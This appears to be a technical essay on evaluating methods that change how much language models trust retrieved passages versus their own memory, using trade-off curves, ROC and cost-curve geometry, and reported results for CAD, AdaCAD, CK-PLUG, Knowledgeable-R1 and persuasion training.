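Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to commit to their test conditions before seeing results and to report all of them, including those where the new method doesn't win. This advice also applies to the settings plotted on a trade-off curve.

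### Thresholds and decoding weights

A confidence threshold is the control that takes the least computation. The evaluator saves two replies to each question, a closed-book reply with a confidence score and a reply given with the passage. As in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the evaluator then uses the closed-book reply if its confidence exceeds *t* and the other reply if not. Because both replies are saved, the evaluator can vary *t* to compute the whole curve without running the model again.

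If the model copies passages accurately, this curve measures how well its confidence separates right closed-book answers from wrong ones. *R* is the share of wrong closed-book answers with confidence at or below *t*, and *W* is the share of right ones with confidence above *t*. Neither depends on what the passage claims, so the curve would look the same if every plausible falsehood were replaced with an absurd one. To reward a model for recognising a false passage, the rule must also use the passage, for instance by comparing the model's confidence in its closed-book answer with its confidence in the passage's answer.

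A second kind of control acts on decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (a separate paper from the one on TRACE, which has the same main title), needs no training and has a single parameter, α. Before each token, it computes the model's probabilities with and without the passage. If the passage has made the model less certain, as measured by entropy, CK-PLUG suspects a conflict and gives each candidate token *x* the score

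*α · log p(x | question) + (1 − α) · log [p(x | passage, question) / p(x | question)]*

The first term measures how likely the token is based on the model's memory, and the second measures how much the passage raised the token's probability. The expression depends only on memory at α = 1 and only on the passage's contribution at α = 0. At α = 0.5 it reduces to half of log *p*(*x* | passage, question), which ranks tokens in the same order as the model normally would. That setting should therefore be close to ordinary decoding, although CK-PLUG also limits which tokens qualify.

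In one test, the passage named Montreal as the capital of the Habsburg monarchy. Llama-3-8B answered "Montreal" at α = 0 and "Vienna" at α = 1. The table shows how often two models gave each kind of answer on Natural Questions with passages altered in this way.

| Setting | Llama-3-8B: passage's false answer | Llama-3-8B: original answer | Qwen2.5-7B: passage's false answer | Qwen2.5-7B: original answer |
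|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CK-PLUG | 43.9% | 34.1% | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| α = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 85.4% | 8.3% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 72.0% | 26.8% |
| α = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 30.2% | 51.4% |

The original answers are the true ones, so their columns approximate wrong-passage accuracy. (Qwen's first row adds up to more than 100%, so some replies must have contained both answers.) Because every passage in this sweep was false, the sweep gives each point's height on the plot but not its horizontal position. Anyone who judged by height alone would choose α = 1.

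The unmeasured harm would appear on accurate passages that correct the model's memory. CK-PLUG's conflict check probably can't exclude these passages, because it detects only that a passage made the model less certain, and a true correction can do that too. The paper also reports results on six ordinary retrieval tasks, but there a formula sets α from the entropies, so those results don't sweep α either.

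A decoding control can also damage the text. When the researchers applied the formula to every token instead of only to the suspected conflicts, the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that contained either answer fell from 82.4% to 53.8% at α = 0 and from 86.7% to 73.2% at α = 1. This damage can lower both accuracies at once, so the share of "neither" answers belongs next to the curve.

*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) also uses a parameter called α, but there zero means no change and negative values make the model rely more on memory. Setting α to −2 lowered a score for sensitivity to context by 15.9 for a LLaMA model and 32.8 for a Qwen model. The same setting can therefore mean different things in two methods and have about twice the effect in one model as in another. This is a good reason to compare whole curves rather than models at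 matching settings.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it relies on context or memory. Steering along this direction matched or outperformed a prompt instruction on several datasets, but it requires access to the model's internals. When Dong and colleagues used activation steering to make models act more readily, the criterion shifted without a significant change in sensitivity, as it should with a good control.

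### Wording and stated shares

With a commercial model, the evaluator can often change only the prompt. One version might call the passage reliable, another make no comment, and a third warn that the passage may contain errors. These prompts give a few separate points, and the evaluator has to measure their order because a warning might have no effect or might mostly make the model abstain.

Stating in the prompt what share of the passages is accurate allows finer steps. The prompt might give the share as 20%, then 50%, then 80%, while the passages stay the same. Evidence that such a sentence can work comes from a different task. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and stated in the prompt what share came from an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns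 a text predictor into an assistant.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. The average shift over all 72 was 1.19, while sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14 in no consistent direction. A shift of 1.19 is large enough to move a model with a *d′* of 1 from (0.46, 0.86) to (0.86, 0.46) on the plot, if the model always gives one of the two candidate answers and the shift is centred on zero.

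The result is a limited guide to passages. In the other 24 comparisons the criterion didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. The interval for the change in sensitivity excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. Many of the models could barely tell the two kinds of text apart to begin with, so the study doesn't show that a model that can tell them apart well would still do so when the stated share changes.

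The size of the response also varied widely. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated percentage from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77. The models' log-odds shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 before post-training, and for five of the six they shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 afterwards. For one post-trained model, naming the human share first cut the shift from 10.65 to 5.61. The stated percentage therefore works best as a label for the setting.

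### Controls that change too much

Temperature, which sets how randomly a model samples its words, is a poor control for drawing the curve because it changes more than the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models on factual questions at seven temperatures. The criterion moved as expected, but a measure of how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones also changed. Temperature also affects the answers themselves. On one set of questions, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

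Controls set during training have a related problem. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training on longer contexts can help a model when the context is useful but hurt it when the context is absent or misleading. It suggests that the model may store less in its parameters and so have less to rely on when the context doesn't help. Such a control changes what the model remembers, and therefore which questions conflict with its memory. Knowledgeable-R1 has adjustable weights in its training objective, so it would also need a new training run and a new closed-book test for every point on the curve.

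### Five settings at three shares

The table shows five invented points from a sweep on conflict questions, ordered from the setting where the model relies on passages most to the one where it relies on them least. The last three columns give the pooled score for different shares of correct passages.

| Setting | *R* | *W* | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.8 | *f* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 78.0% | **90.8%** |
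| B | 0.90 | 0.35 | 62.5% | **79.0%** | 87.3% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.55 | **67.5%** | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 65.0% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| E | 0.30 | 0.80 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 32.5% |

The best of the five depends on the share of passages that are right. By the tie formula, A is best when that share is above 83%, B between 67% and 83%, C between 43% and 67%, D between 25% and 43%, and E below 25%.

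However, the much simpler policy of always copying the passage does better at two of the three shares, scoring 80% at *f* = 0.8 and 95% at *f* = 0.95 if a program can copy without mistakes. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) call the conditions under which a classifier beats the trivial ones that give every case the same label its operating range. The operating range of this sweep runs from about *f* = 0.33 to 0.78. Always following the passage is best above that range, and always ignoring it is best below. Within the range, the best choice is always B, C or D, so A and E are never worth using.

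### Equal-score lines and the frontier

The same choices can be read off the plot with a ruler. For a given *f*, all points with the same pooled score lie on a straight line with slope

*−f / (1 − f)*

The slope is −1 at *f* = 0.5, −4 at 0.8 and −19 at 0.95. At 0.8, a method must gain four points of wrong-passage accuracy to offset a loss of one point of right-passage accuracy. To find the best setting, the evaluator holds the ruler at the slope for *f* and slides it up and to the right. The last point it touches is the best setting. The line from A to B has a slope of −5 and the line from B to C a slope of −2. Since −4 is between the two, the ruler touches B last. If one error matters more than the other, the evaluator uses the cost-adjusted share *f′* instead of *f*.

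The points that a ruler can touch last at some slope are the corners of the convex hull. The hull is the shape a string would take if stretched tightly around all the points. Its upper-right edge is the frontier, and a point inside the hull is never the best choice. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett prove that for any mix of classes and costs, some corner of the hull does at least as well as every other available classifier.

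An operator can also reach any point on the straight edges between the corners by choosing randomly between two settings. If a fair coin toss decides whether each question uses setting C or D, then over many questions, accuracy with right passages averages 0.70, halfway between C's 0.80 and D's 0.60. Wrong-passage accuracy averages 0.625 in the same way. A weighted coin gives the other points on the line between C and D.

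Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved this in *Realisable Classifiers* (1998) and checked it on medical data. They drew the hull from the results of two simple thyroid disease classifiers on 1,700 patients. They then applied the coin-tossing mixtures to 1,700 other patients, and the accuracies matched those predicted from the hull.

Mixing doesn't raise the best pooled score, because at any *f* one end of the line does at least as well as the points between, but it helps when the operator has to meet a limit. Suppose a company requires a wrong-passage accuracy of at least 0.60. C reaches only 0.55, and D meets the limit but has a right-passage accuracy of only 0.60. Using D for a third of the questions and C for the rest gives exactly 0.60 on wrong passages and 0.73 on right ones. However, a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers, unless the program derives the toss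 from the question.

### Placing a new method on the plot

Now suppose that two research groups publish new methods for the same model, whose default is setting A.

The first method reaches (0.70, 0.60). Compared with A, its accuracy is 50 points higher on wrong passages and 25 points lower on right ones, and its mean accuracy rises from 52.5% to 65%. But it lies inside the frontier, because choosing between C and D at random with equal probability gives the same accuracy on right passages and 2.5 points more on wrong ones, using a control the model already had. A reader who compares the method with each setting separately could miss this, because no single setting beats it on both accuracies.

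The second method reaches (0.85, 0.50). Its gain in resistance over A is smaller, at 40 points, but it lies outside the frontier because an even mix of B and C has the same right-passage accuracy and only 0.45 on wrong passages. The second method is the best choice when *f* is between 0.5 and 0.75.

Someone who tested only the three shares in the table would miss this advantage and conclude that the second method adds nothing. It ties with C at *f* = 0.5, scores 78% to B's 79% at 0.8, and trails A by more than 7 points at 0.95.

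With 400 questions, a 5-point gap between the new method and the old settings could still be due to chance. The evaluator should therefore run both on the same questions and use a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the gap.

### ROC curves and cost curves

This geometry comes from work on classifiers and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). An ROC plot has the hit rate *H* on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate *F* on the horizontal axis. If every reply gives either the passage's answer or the closed-book answer, then *H* = *R* and *F* = 1 − *W*, and rotating the trade-off plot 90° anticlockwise gives an ROC plot. This correspondence no longer holds if some replies match neither source.

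Cost curves, the straight lines that Holte draws for classifiers, contain the same information. Each point on the ROC plot becomes a line, and each edge of the hull becomes the point where two lines cross. The lowest line at each share is GRACE's convex best score flipped vertically. The two-accuracy plot is better for checking whether a method extends the frontier, while cost curves make it easier to see which setting to use at a given share and how much a wrong choice would lose.

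Drummond and Holte use "operating point" to mean a combination of class shares and costs, not a model's setting.

### Area under the curve

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for blind choice and 1 for perfect judgement. The area under the trade-off curve is the same when the correspondence holds. The curve through the five invented settings has an area of 0.68 under it when the two corners are added as endpoints.

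A second invented model has points at (0.94, 0.05), (0.85, 0.30), (0.75, 0.60), (0.60, 0.80) and (0.30, 0.95). Its area is larger, at 0.72, but most of the extra area lies where it rejects many right passages. The curves cross at a right-passage accuracy between 0.75 and 0.80. With each model at its best setting, the first scores higher whenever more than 56% of the passages are right, so an operator with a decent search engine would choose the wrong model by comparing areas.

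Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects curves to cross often, because researchers tend to compare similar classifiers. His deeper objection is that the area under the curve uses a different weighting for each classifier. If an operator always chooses the best threshold for the given misclassification costs, the area amounts to an average loss over many possible cost ratios, and the weight on each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores. Hand proposes a measure that uses the same weighting for every classifier.

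*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, defends the area under the curve against the criticism that it is incoherent. An evaluator of passages can mostly avoid this dispute, because an operator usually has some idea of *f*, say between 0.6 and 0.8, and can compare the models' best scores over that range.

### Settings tuned on the test data

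A curve is optimistic if the evaluator used the test questions to choose its settings. This happened in *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), which has a model try again when its uncertainty is high. The researchers chose 16 pairs of uncertainty thresholds after seeing where right and wrong answers overlapped on the same benchmark they used for the sweep. They disclose this and treat the sweep as an aid to tuning.

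The frontier makes the problem worse because it keeps the outermost points, including those that are there by luck. Suppose 16 settings all have a true wrong-passage accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator measures each on 400 questions. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 64%. The excess is smaller, but still present, when the settings share their questions. Evaluators can correct for it by finding the corners of the hull on one set of questions and reporting how those same settings do on another, as Scott and colleagues did. A new method and the old control should also be tuned and tested the same way, since a method tuned on 50 settings will beat a baseline tuned on three partly by chance.

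### Models with a single setting

Some systems offer no usable control, and published results often include only one setting for each model. A single point still gives a frontier, because an operator can mix the model with the two trivial policies. This frontier consists of two line segments, one from (0, 1) to the model's point and one from there to (1, 0).

The area under those lines is (*R* + *W*)/2, the mean of the two accuracies. Comparing it with the area under another model's full sweep is biased against the model with one setting, because extra points can enlarge the area under a frontier but never reduce it. For example, setting C alone gives an area of 0.675, while the hull of all five settings and the two corners gives about 0.70.

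The operating range is also easy to compute from one point. These are the ranges for three of the models in ClashEval, assuming that a simple program could copy the passage's answer perfectly.

| Model | *R* | *W* | Share of right passages at which it beats both trivial policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.901 | 0.585 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.903 | 0.327 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Llama-3 | 0.793 | 0.208 | almost none |

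If 90% of the passages in conflicts had been right, even Claude Opus, the best of these 2024 models, would have scored lower than a program that always copied the passage. A control that made Opus follow passages more often might have kept its score above the program's, but one published point per model isn't enough to check this.

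## Testing methods that change how much a model trusts context

Evaluators should measure accuracy with correct context and with misleading context before and after applying a new method, using the same questions, prompts and scoring. If one accuracy rises and the other falls, they also have to compare the result with the best trade-offs between the two that were already possible without the method. Many published methods only increase or only decrease how much a model trusts context, and are often evaluated on tests where that change improves the score.

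### Contrastive decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues introduced, makes a model rely more on its passage without any training. Before each token, a program runs the model twice, with the passage and without it, and gives each candidate token *x* the score

*p(x | passage, question) × [p(x | passage, question) / p(x | question)]^α*

The ratio in brackets measures how much the passage raised the token's probability. At α = 0 the score is the model's ordinary probability, and larger values of α amplify the passage's effect.

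Suppose a model learned during training that Juan Soto plays for the Padres, but its context states that he joined the Mets. The figures in the first two columns are invented, and the rest are calculated with the formula and rescaled to total 100%. For simplicity, each team name is one token, and all other words together count as one.

| Next word | Without the passage | With the passage | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD, α ≈ 0.15 |
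|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padres | 90% | 50% | 3% | 37% |
| Mets | 2% | 45% | 97% | 59% |
| anything else | 8% | 5% | under 1% | 4% |

Ordinary decoding would keep "Padres", and CAD corrects it. But if the model rightly remembers the Mets and the passage falsely names the White Sox, the same percentages would make CAD choose the White Sox with the same 97% probability, because the formula doesn't account for which source is right.

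Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding (CAD) on NQ-Swap, which uses the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues and counts the false answer planted in each passage as correct. With CAD, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, which shows only that the model copied more false answers. Its score with unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so CAD helped this early model use true text.

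A fixed α can also make answers worse when the passage and the model's memory agree. One cause, according to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the ratio can promote a word that has a tiny probability without the passage, even when the word is also unlikely with the passage. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, a Llama model using CAD replied with a sentence about a man who had climbed its stairs in record time.

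### AdaCAD

That example comes from *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), which sets α for each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's two lists of probabilities. To calculate it, the program averages the lists, measures how far each is from the average, and takes the mean of the two distances. The divergence is zero if the lists are identical and reaches its maximum if they have no likely words in common. The released code uses natural logarithms, which make the maximum about 0.69. In the Soto example, the divergence is about 0.15, enough to make "Mets" the most likely word.

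Wang and colleagues compared the methods on NQ-Swap and on a set in which they inserted Llama-3-70B's own closed-book answer into each passage, so that the passage agreed with the model's memory.

| Decoding | Passage altered to a different answer | Passage altered to the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD keeps some of CAD's gain and avoids most of its damage. But both columns count the passage's answer as correct, so neither measures resistance to false passages.

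AdaCAD's lead over CAD also depends heavily on how CAD is tuned. On five other datasets, Llama-3-8B averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD and 43.3% with CAD at α = 1, a value that suits NQ-Swap. When Wang and colleagues tuned α on separate questions for each dataset, CAD's average rose to 59.2%, which cut AdaCAD's lead from 19.3 points to 3.4.

Pham Van and Tran tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B on GRACE. The first two columns of figures use GRACE's correct-minus-wrong score. The last three cover only the 267 questions that the model answered correctly without a context, each asked again with a wrong one.

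| Method | Right contexts | Wrong contexts | Known questions, wrong context: true answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | −19.1 | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| CAD | 60.3 | −45.5 | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 57.6 | −4.1 | 32.2% | 51.3% | 16.5% |

Compared with the plain reader, AdaCAD scores 11.1 points higher on right contexts and 42.4 points lower on wrong ones. By the tie formula, it does better overall only when more than about 79% of these contexts are right.

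An evaluator who counted only true answers would miss the loss. On the 267 known questions, AdaCAD gave the true answer 92.8% of the time when the context was right, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader, and it was also very slightly ahead when the context was wrong. But with a wrong context, the plain reader usually abstained, while AdaCAD usually gave a false answer.

Some of this difference may come from the prompts rather than the decoding. The plain reader's prompt includes an instruction to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supports an answer, while CAD and AdaCAD used the prompts from AdaCAD's code. Stronger amplification alone can't explain the errors, because CAD applies a larger α than AdaCAD can, yet produced fewer wrong answers with the same prompts. Running AdaCAD's prompts with α set to zero would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the decoding.

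### Why a divergence gives no direction

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays the same if we swap the two lists of probabilities, so α can be the same whether a correct passage contradicts a false memory or a false passage contradicts a correct memory. AdaCAD pushes towards the passage in both cases.

Pham Van and Tran prove that a signal cannot help a model choose between conflicting sources if it is statistically unrelated to which one is right. The odds that each source is right are then the same for every value of the signal, so the best policy is too. Symmetry doesn't guarantee this condition. For example, if a model's true memories were stronger than its false ones, false passages might produce larger divergences when the model's memory was correct, so the researchers had to measure whether the condition held.

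AdaCAD's α is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the context. At the first token of each reply, it averaged 0.335 with the wrong context and 0.284 with the right one, and it was higher with the wrong context for 62% of questions. A high divergence is therefore a weak sign that the context is wrong, probably because right contexts agree with the model's memory more often. Yet AdaCAD gives the context more weight when the divergence is higher.

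When the context was wrong, α averaged 0.345 if the closed-book answer was right and 0.343 if that answer was also wrong. A similar check with Qwen gave 0.169 in both cases. This supports the claim that α doesn't depend on whether the model's memory is right. It isn't quite a test of which source to trust, because both sources are wrong when the closed-book answer is also wrong. A more direct test would compare questions where only the memory is right with questions where only the context is right.

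The researchers also divided the wrong contexts into three equal groups by α at the first token. AdaCAD scored −38.2 in the group with the lowest α, −67.1 in the middle group and −79.1 in the highest, while the plain reader's scores showed no clear trend. When they averaged α over the whole reply instead, AdaCAD's trend disappeared. The proof doesn't cover CK-PLUG, because its entropy-based weight is not symmetric.

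### Training a model to resist, to accept, or both

Training can also be one-sided. Context-DPO, for example, rewards only agreement with false passages. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared training models only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, and to do both.

The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions, with instructions to argue in different ways and to be either receptive or stubborn. Each turn branched into several possible replies. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then used direct preference optimisation to train models to prefer the high-scoring replies. One version of the training data contained only cases where the model should resist, another only cases where it should accept, and a third an equal number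 of each.

Half of the test dialogues challenged a true answer with a false one, and the other half challenged a false answer with a true one. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers in each half, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Llama-3.1-70B: resisting | accepting | Llama-3.1-8B: resisting | accepting | Mistral-7B: resisting | accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
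| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 27.6 | 57.4 | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 54.7 | 19.4 | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Resist-only training made all three models reject most corrections. It didn't even help Llama-3.1-70B resist, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. A test that measures only resistance can hide the rejected corrections. On the FARM dataset, which measures how often models adopt misinformation, the 70B model's rate fell from 60.8% to 15.1% after resist-only training and to 22.7% after balanced training. Judged by FARM alone, the resist-only version would be the best of the three, although it accepts only one correction in seven. Its results varied widely between runs.

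Balanced training made both Llama models better at accepting correct challenges and resisting incorrect ones, though the 8B model gained only one point at accepting. Mistral gained 27.7 points at resisting but lost 6.4 at accepting, so the untrained version would still do better if more than about 81% of the challenges were correct. Even so, training gave Mistral a much better tradeoff between the two. Mixing the untrained model with a program that never changes its answer could match the trained version's 59.2% at accepting, but would reach only about 33% at resisting.

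Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the trained 8B model change its answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the alternative predicted its choice 96% of the time. Unlike a divergence, these two probabilities show which answer is more plausible to the model. They would do little to protect against the White Sox passage, which is as plausible as the truth.

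In this study, another speaker in a dialogue pressures the model, so the results may not carry over to retrieved passages. A model might give more weight to an encyclopedia article than to an opponent who tells it that it is wrong, or react differently to a claim repeated over several turns than to the same claim in a passage.

### CUB

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods on up to nine language models (not every method works with every model). The methods are fine-tuning, choosing the best of 12 prompts, a multi-agent check, two contrastive decoders, and two versions of a technique that disables the parts of the network most responsible for using either memory or context.

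The benchmark uses three types of context. Gold contexts are relevant and agree with the model's memory or the reference answer, conflicting contexts are relevant and contradict one of them, and irrelevant contexts should not change the model's answer. For the utilisation score, the model earns a point if it gives the context's answer when the context is gold or conflicting, or repeats its closed-book answer when the context is irrelevant.

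Many of CUB's conflicting contexts are false, because two of its three datasets create them by substituting a wrong answer. A model gets a perfect utilisation score if it follows all relevant context, including false statements, and ignores irrelevant context. CUB therefore measures robustness only to irrelevant text. This matters for the multi-agent check, in which one agent judges whether the context is relevant and another checks whether the reply is faithful to it and, if not, prompts a revision. If a model correctly rejected a relevant but false statement, the second agent would prompt it to change its reply to match that statement.

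Hagström and colleagues also report accuracy. They tune each method's settings on separate questions to maximise the average utilisation score, so an operator worried about false passages would have to tune them again with a different target.

The benchmark is still good evidence that gains on one kind of context can reduce performance on another. Most of the methods did not handle all three types well, and some improved robustness to irrelevant contexts but made the model use relevant ones less. Many also performed better on simple synthetic data than on natural data, which is a concern for every method in this section tested on altered passages.

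### Confidence reasoning

Huang and colleagues try to improve both accuracies by having the model compare its confidence in the two sources. They test two approaches:

- **Self-guided reasoning** leaves the decision to the model. In the implicit version, the prompt warns that the passage may be wrong and places it after the question, an order that made the model rely more on memory in early trials. In the explicit version, the model answers once from memory and once from the passage, then writes out how far it trusts each answer before choosing.
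- **Rule-based reasoning** takes the same two answers but leaves the choice to a fixed rule. The rule might be the confidence threshold described earlier, or it might choose whichever answer has the higher average token probability.

Self-guided reasoning worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, raising the mean of the two accuracies by 24.2 and 17.8 points, respectively, over a prompt that simply included the passage. The table adds those gains to the earlier averages.

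| Model | Passage in the prompt | Always ignoring the passage | Self-guided reasoning | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 70.8 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 79.5 |

GPT-4o gained 24.2 points, but it could have gained 16.9 of them by ignoring every passage, so only the other 7.3 required some judgement. GPT-4o mini gained less overall, but 10.5 points more than it would have gained by ignoring every passage.

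A mean of 78.1% also doesn't show the accuracy on each type of passage. A model could score about 100% on right passages and 56% on wrong ones, or about 85% and 71%.

For Llama-3-8B, a tuned confidence threshold did better than self-guided reasoning, with a mean of about 61%, compared with 47.4% for ignoring every passage. Huang and colleagues attribute the threshold's advantage to the small model's difficulty reasoning about which source is right. With a stronger model, they argue, noisy confidence scores and the crudeness of the rule limit how well the threshold works.

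The researchers also trained Llama to reason better with Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO). When the model's closed-book answer is wrong, they give it a correct passage and use its explanation of why the passage is right as the preferred reply. They then falsely tell the model that its own answer is right and use the resulting explanation as the rejected reply. When the closed-book answer is right, they supply a wrong passage, prefer the explanation that defends the model's answer, and reject the one that defends the passage. The training data therefore covers both kinds of conflict in which only one source is right. CR-DPO improved Llama's results by an average of 8.9 points, with gains both on datasets included in the training data and on those left out.

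Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a similar procedure on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2,250 altered passages. Accuracy was 63.0% with an ordinary prompt and 63.7% with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step but didn't mention conflict. Adding a sentence that told the model to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%. A five-step procedure that extracts both answers and isolates the disputed claim reached 78.1%.

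These figures show that a simple warning can achieve much of the gain, but they are a poor measure of resistance to misleading context. The model's closed-book accuracy was only 44.7%, and it scored 18 points higher with the altered passages and the ordinary prompt, so many of those passages must have contained useful information. The figures also cover only altered passages, so they don't show how many true ones the prompts would lead the model to reject.

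### Knowledgeable-R1

Knowledgeable-R1 trains both behaviours with reinforcement learning. It builds on GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt, rewards correct answers, and raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of sampled replies that all fail. If a false passage misleads the model in every reply, the rewards are all zero and so are the advantages, even if the model could have answered correctly from memory.

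*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* solves this by sampling half of the replies without the passage. The training then has three objectives:

1. Improve the closed-book replies by comparing them with one another.
2. Improve the replies written with the passage.
3. Treat the closed-book replies as if the model had written them with the passage in the prompt, and make the successful ones more likely there.

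For the third objective, the method pools closed-book replies with replies given with the passage. Suppose three of four closed-book replies are true and all four replies given with the passage are false. The mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each true reply has an advantage of about +1.3. The model learns to give its remembered answer despite the passage.

To protect the model's memory, the method also multiplies the negative advantages of closed-book replies by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which it updates during training. In one run, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps, after which the third objective hardly penalised the model for sticking to a wrong memory.

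This adjustment has the clearest effect on conflict questions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA's multi-conflict questions, with closed-book answers from the untrained model. The untrained model's first figure was calculated from the paper's overall and known-question scores.

| Version | Right passage, memory wrong | Wrong passage, memory right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.6% | 19.7% |
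| GRPO | 72.2% | 46.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 without the adaptive β | 72.6% | 52.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 69.1% | 79.6% |

Adapting β raised resistance to misleading context by 27 points and lowered the score on corrections by 3.6 points. Both trained methods did much better than the untrained model on both measures.

### The share at which GRPO wins

On multi-hop questions, counting all questions, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 75.08% with right passages and 43.94% with wrong ones. GRPO scored 77.56% and 26.94%. The two tie at

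*f\* = (43.94 − 26.94) / [(77.56 − 75.08) + (43.94 − 26.94)] ≈ 0.87*

GRPO is better when more than about 87% of the passages are right, which may well be true of a good search engine.

The tie point is imprecise. The percentages are consistent with a test of 606 questions with right passages and 594 others with wrong ones, so the 2.48-point difference amounts to only 15 questions. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval around that difference extends nearly five points either way. GRPO might therefore win once the share of right passages reaches about 0.7, or it might not win at any share.

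The result for Qwen2.5-7B is also the most favourable of the four models.

| Model, multi-hop questions | GRPO: right | wrong | Knowledgeable-R1: right | wrong | GRPO wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.96 | 19.87 | 66.17 | 28.79 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.56 | 26.94 | 75.08 | 43.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.60 | 38.89 | 70.63 | 47.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.05 | 41.58 | 73.76 | 55.39 | 0.76 |

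According to the paper's abstract, the method causes no degradation when the context is fully accurate. This is true relative to the untrained models, all of which improved. But with correct passages, every model in the table scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than it did with GRPO. On single-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than it did with GRPO for both kinds of passage.

Still, Knowledgeable-R1 did more than make a GRPO model trust its passages less. Mixing the GRPO model's replies with its own closed-book replies until accuracy with correct passages fell by 2.48 points would raise accuracy with wrong passages by about a quarter of a point. Knowledgeable-R1 raised it by 17 points with the same loss. A better control, such as a confidence threshold, might narrow that gap.

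Changing the weights of the three objectives shifts the balance between performance with right passages and performance with wrong ones. On multi-conflict questions, the default of equal weights scores 75.51% with right passages and 37.34% with wrong ones. Doubling the weight on the second objective changes these scores to 78.04% and 32.73%, both higher than GRPO's 77.36% and 19.74%. The lead over GRPO with right passages is only four questions and could easily be chance, unlike the 13-point lead with wrong passages. The doubled weight is better than the default when more than about 65% of passages are right. These scores come from the test set, so the choice of weight needs confirming on new questions.

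### Do both accuracies really rise together?

The results for Knowledgeable-R1 and balanced persuasion training show that the trade-off between following correct context and resisting misleading context isn't fixed. A model can have information that it doesn't use in its ordinary replies, and training or prompting can get the model to use it. Two conditions limit how well this works.

First, the model must know something relevant. On multi-hop questions with wrong passages, Knowledgeable-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32.5% to 89.6% on questions the model had answered correctly closed-book. On the rest, accuracy rose from about 7% to 28%, and some of that gain may come from true facts left in the passages. Pham Van and Tran's system shows the same limit. On GRACE questions of four unfamiliar types, where the contexts were right and the model knew little, the system only tied with the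 best existing method, and on housing law it did worse than the plain reader.

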